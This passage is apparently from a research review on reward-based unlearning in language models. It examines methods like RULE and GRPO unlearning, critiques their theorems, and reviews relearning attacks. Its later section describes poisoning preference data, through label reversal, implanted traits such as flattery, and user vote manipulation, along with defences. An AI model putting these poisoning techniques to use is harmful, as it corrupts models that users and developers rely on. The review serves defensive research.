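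RULE used 12% of the forget set and boundary data equal to 8% of the retained set, while the other methods used the whole forget set. Zhang and colleagues report gains of up to 17.5 points in forgetting and 16.3 in naturalness over the best earlier methods, but the two gains come from different versions of RULE. Both lost more related knowledge than the two earlier methods in the table, and the version that forgot most lost 23.4 points on related subjects. The claim that RULE preserves general utility is based on separate tests of reasoning, truthfulness, factual knowledge and fluency, which wouldn't detect this loss of related knowledge.

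Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay What Matters*, tried to reduce the damage with a replay buffer. They observed that the model soon handles easy questions well and then learns little from them, while it keeps earning low rewards on hard ones near the boundary. Their method stores the low-reward answers and trains on them later, adjusting each one's weight for how likely the current model is to give it.

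In an experiment that removed knowledge of the Harry Potter books from a 7-billion-parameter model, a buffer of hard questions raised the retained score from 46.3 to 56.2 without weakening the forgetting. A buffer of random questions gave no improvement, so the gain came from choosing hard ones. This fits Kauvar and colleagues' finding that an agent adapts faster when it replays records it predicted badly. On the famous-people benchmark, though, the retained score rose by only 0.4 points and naturalness fell by 7.

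### Penalising forbidden terms

In *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026) use GRPO with a simpler reward. For each target, GPT-4 extracts descriptive names and phrases, using the model's own answers as a guide. The researchers check the list and keep 50 entries. An answer earns 1 if it contains none of them and 0 otherwise. The method uses no boundary questions, but a penalty on KL divergence discourages large changes to the model.

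Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that a model can satisfy this rule by paraphrasing. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) instead uses a second language model to judge whether an answer reveals the target knowledge and whether it is still readable.

The first of three theorems by Zaradoukas and colleagues implies that each GRPO update multiplies the chance of a forbidden answer by at most 1 − ηε, where η is the step size and ε limits how far one update can move the model. Repeated updates would bring the chance towards zero. But the proof treats this maximum change as if it were also a minimum. If every sampled answer contains a forbidden term, all the GRPO scores are zero and the reward doesn't change the model. A weaker version of the theorem guarantees only that the final chance is no higher than the original model's.

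The second theorem limits the loss of performance on retained questions:

change in average performance ≤ √(KL divergence / 2)

The measured divergence of about 0.05 gives a limit of 0.158 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a model that scored 0.68 could fall to 0.52 without violating it. The theorem also depends on the divergence on retained questions, whereas the training penalty applies to questions about the target. Under a third theorem, the average loss approaches that of a retrained model, but a similar loss on retained tasks doesn't show that the target knowledge is gone.

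In the main experiments, on the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-Mini, the new method lowered the score on direct questions about the target from 0.523 to 0.422. NPO lowered it to 0.257 but did more damage to related knowledge. The score for related knowledge fell from 0.538 to 0.457 with NPO and to 0.525 with the new method. The researchers emphasise that their forget data contain up to 46 times fewer tokens, or pieces of text, than those of other methods. The factor of 46 comes from the method that uses the most data, and ordinary refusal training needs only about 1.2 times as many tokens as their method.

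### Whether the knowledge is gone

A model that refuses has forgotten in the sense that it performs worse, but it may still hold the knowledge. Zaradoukas and colleagues say it is unclear whether their method erases knowledge or only makes it hard to retrieve. The refusals also reveal what the owner wanted removed, as does an agent's failure in only one grid world.

Pang and colleagues compared RULE with a retrained model on a benchmark of invented authors, where retraining only requires repeating the fine-tuning without the deleted authors. The retrained model's answers about those authors had an overlap of 0.408 with the correct ones, presumably because plausible guesses share some words with the truth. RULE's overlap was only 0.132, so it behaved quite differently from a model that had never seen the data. An auditor might mistake RULE's forget quality of 0.165 for a match, but the test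 covered only 40 questions.

Indirect questions can recover some information that a model doesn't give when asked directly. Zhang and colleagues' GRPO version scored 16.8 on direct questions about the target but 38.3 on adversarial ones, which in this benchmark include role-play, hints and requests in another language. The original model's scores were much closer together, at 70.3 and 74.7.

Relearning, which means briefly fine-tuning the model on the target, is a harder test. The main experiments on RULE and those by Zaradoukas and colleagues don't include it, so the evidence comes from other unlearning methods. In *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026), the original model scored 5.21 on a test of hazardous knowledge. Gradient ascent, the method that Li and colleagues tried on robots, lowered the score to 1.53, but relearning raised it to 4.88. NPO lowered the score to 0.98, and relearning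 raised it to 5.01. Relearning therefore reversed 91% of the drop from gradient ascent and 95% of the drop from NPO.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that knowledge also returned quickly after unlearning with an "I don't know" method, which is closer to refusal training. In *PrivUn* (2026), a model unlearned by gradient ascent revealed 0.49% of the private information when asked directly and 54% after fine-tuning. A retrained model revealed 13% after fine-tuning. The unlearned model was fine-tuned for ten passes through the data and the retrained model for only three, which may explain part of the difference.

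Fine-tuning on the deleted facts can also teach them from scratch. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore measures recovery on facts left out of the fine-tuning, and compares models that had forgotten equally well beforehand. Its method reduces recovery, but relearning still weakens *BLADE* (2026), another recent method.

Refusal training may be especially easy to reverse, because on-policy training tends to keep a model close to the original and so could leave the target knowledge largely intact. Only a relearning test on these models can settle this. When models write out their reasoning, that reasoning also needs to be checked. Zaradoukas and colleagues give an example of a model that is told to forget King and avoids naming him in its final answer, but names him in its reasoning. They leave testing their own method on such models to future work.

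### Poisoned preferences and votes

Reward training also gives outsiders a way to change a model. In preference training, a person sees two answers to a prompt and marks the better one. The developer can fit a reward model to these choices or use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs directly. An attacker who reverses the labels on one topic teaches the model to prefer the worse answers there.

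Overall accuracy can hide such an attack, just as average return can hide a control agent's failure in one context. Suppose one pair in 200 concerns a certain medicine, and an attacker reverses the labels on all such pairs. If a reward model's accuracy on that topic falls from 75% to 25%, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.25 percentage points.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) shows how an attacker can choose which labels to reverse. Suppose the model gives the person's choice a 90% chance of being the better answer. With the correct label, DPO pushes the model towards that choice with a weight of 0.1. Reversing the label makes it push the other way with a weight of 0.9, a total change of 1. At 60%, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, which also add up to 1. In log-linear models, whose features are fixed, each reversed label therefore shifts the gradient by a constant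 amount. The attacker can calculate these shifts in advance and look for a few that together produce the intended behaviour. In a deep network, the shifts generally depend on the model's current parameters, so the calculation is less reliable.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), researchers poisoned about 5% of the preference prompts for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, choosing them at random or from text, mathematics or code. A second language model wrote new pairs of answers in which the preferred one had an unwanted trait, such as flattery, avoiding disputed questions or constantly mentioning goblins. The trained models showed these traits. To counter this, the researchers identified directions in the model's internal activity that represented each trait and used them to intervene during training. A defender using this approach would first need to suspect a particular trait.

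An attacker may need only an ordinary user account. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) show that one user can change a model for everyone through prompts and votes. The user takes advantage of the randomness in the model's answers to get a harmful one, then reinforces it with upvotes and downvotes. The researchers used this method to implant false facts, insecure programming habits and false financial news. Hash checks wouldn't prevent the attack, because the data accurately records the user's votes.

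*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes a lack of offline preference training methods that are robust to an attacker who wants to impose a particular policy. It proposes versions of DPO designed to withstand a limited number of reversed labels. Like COPA, this approach depends on choosing the right limit. In the medicine example, a defence would have to tolerate reversals in 0.5% of the data to withstand an attack on every pair about that topic.

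Limiting each user's total influence would address Hillel and colleagues' attack more directly, if the attacker can't easily open many accounts. Liu and colleagues similarly limited the influence of each trajectory, but tested this on simulated robots and games. A developer who tries this should test the model separately on the suspected topic.

Deletion requests are a risk for language models too. In *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used them to make reasoning models of up to 8 billion parameters give wrong answers with convincing explanations.

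### What carries over from small agents

The experiments support two practical lessons from control agents. Retained examples should include the cases most similar to the target, and an auditor should compare the result with a model that was never trained on the data. The calculations for finding the smallest effective change carry over less well. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to preference training under linear or log-linear assumptions, but says it isn't clear whether the attacks are feasible for more general models.

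The reward-based unlearning experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's largest. Zaradoukas and colleagues found that forgetting became harder as model size increased from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, so success on a small model is weak evidence that a method will work on a large one. Retraining a very large model for comparison is impractical. The model's owner could instead fine-tune one copy on facts about invented people and another without them, then test the removal method on the first copy. This would show how well the method removes recently added facts, but knowledge that appears throughout the original training data may be much harder to remove.
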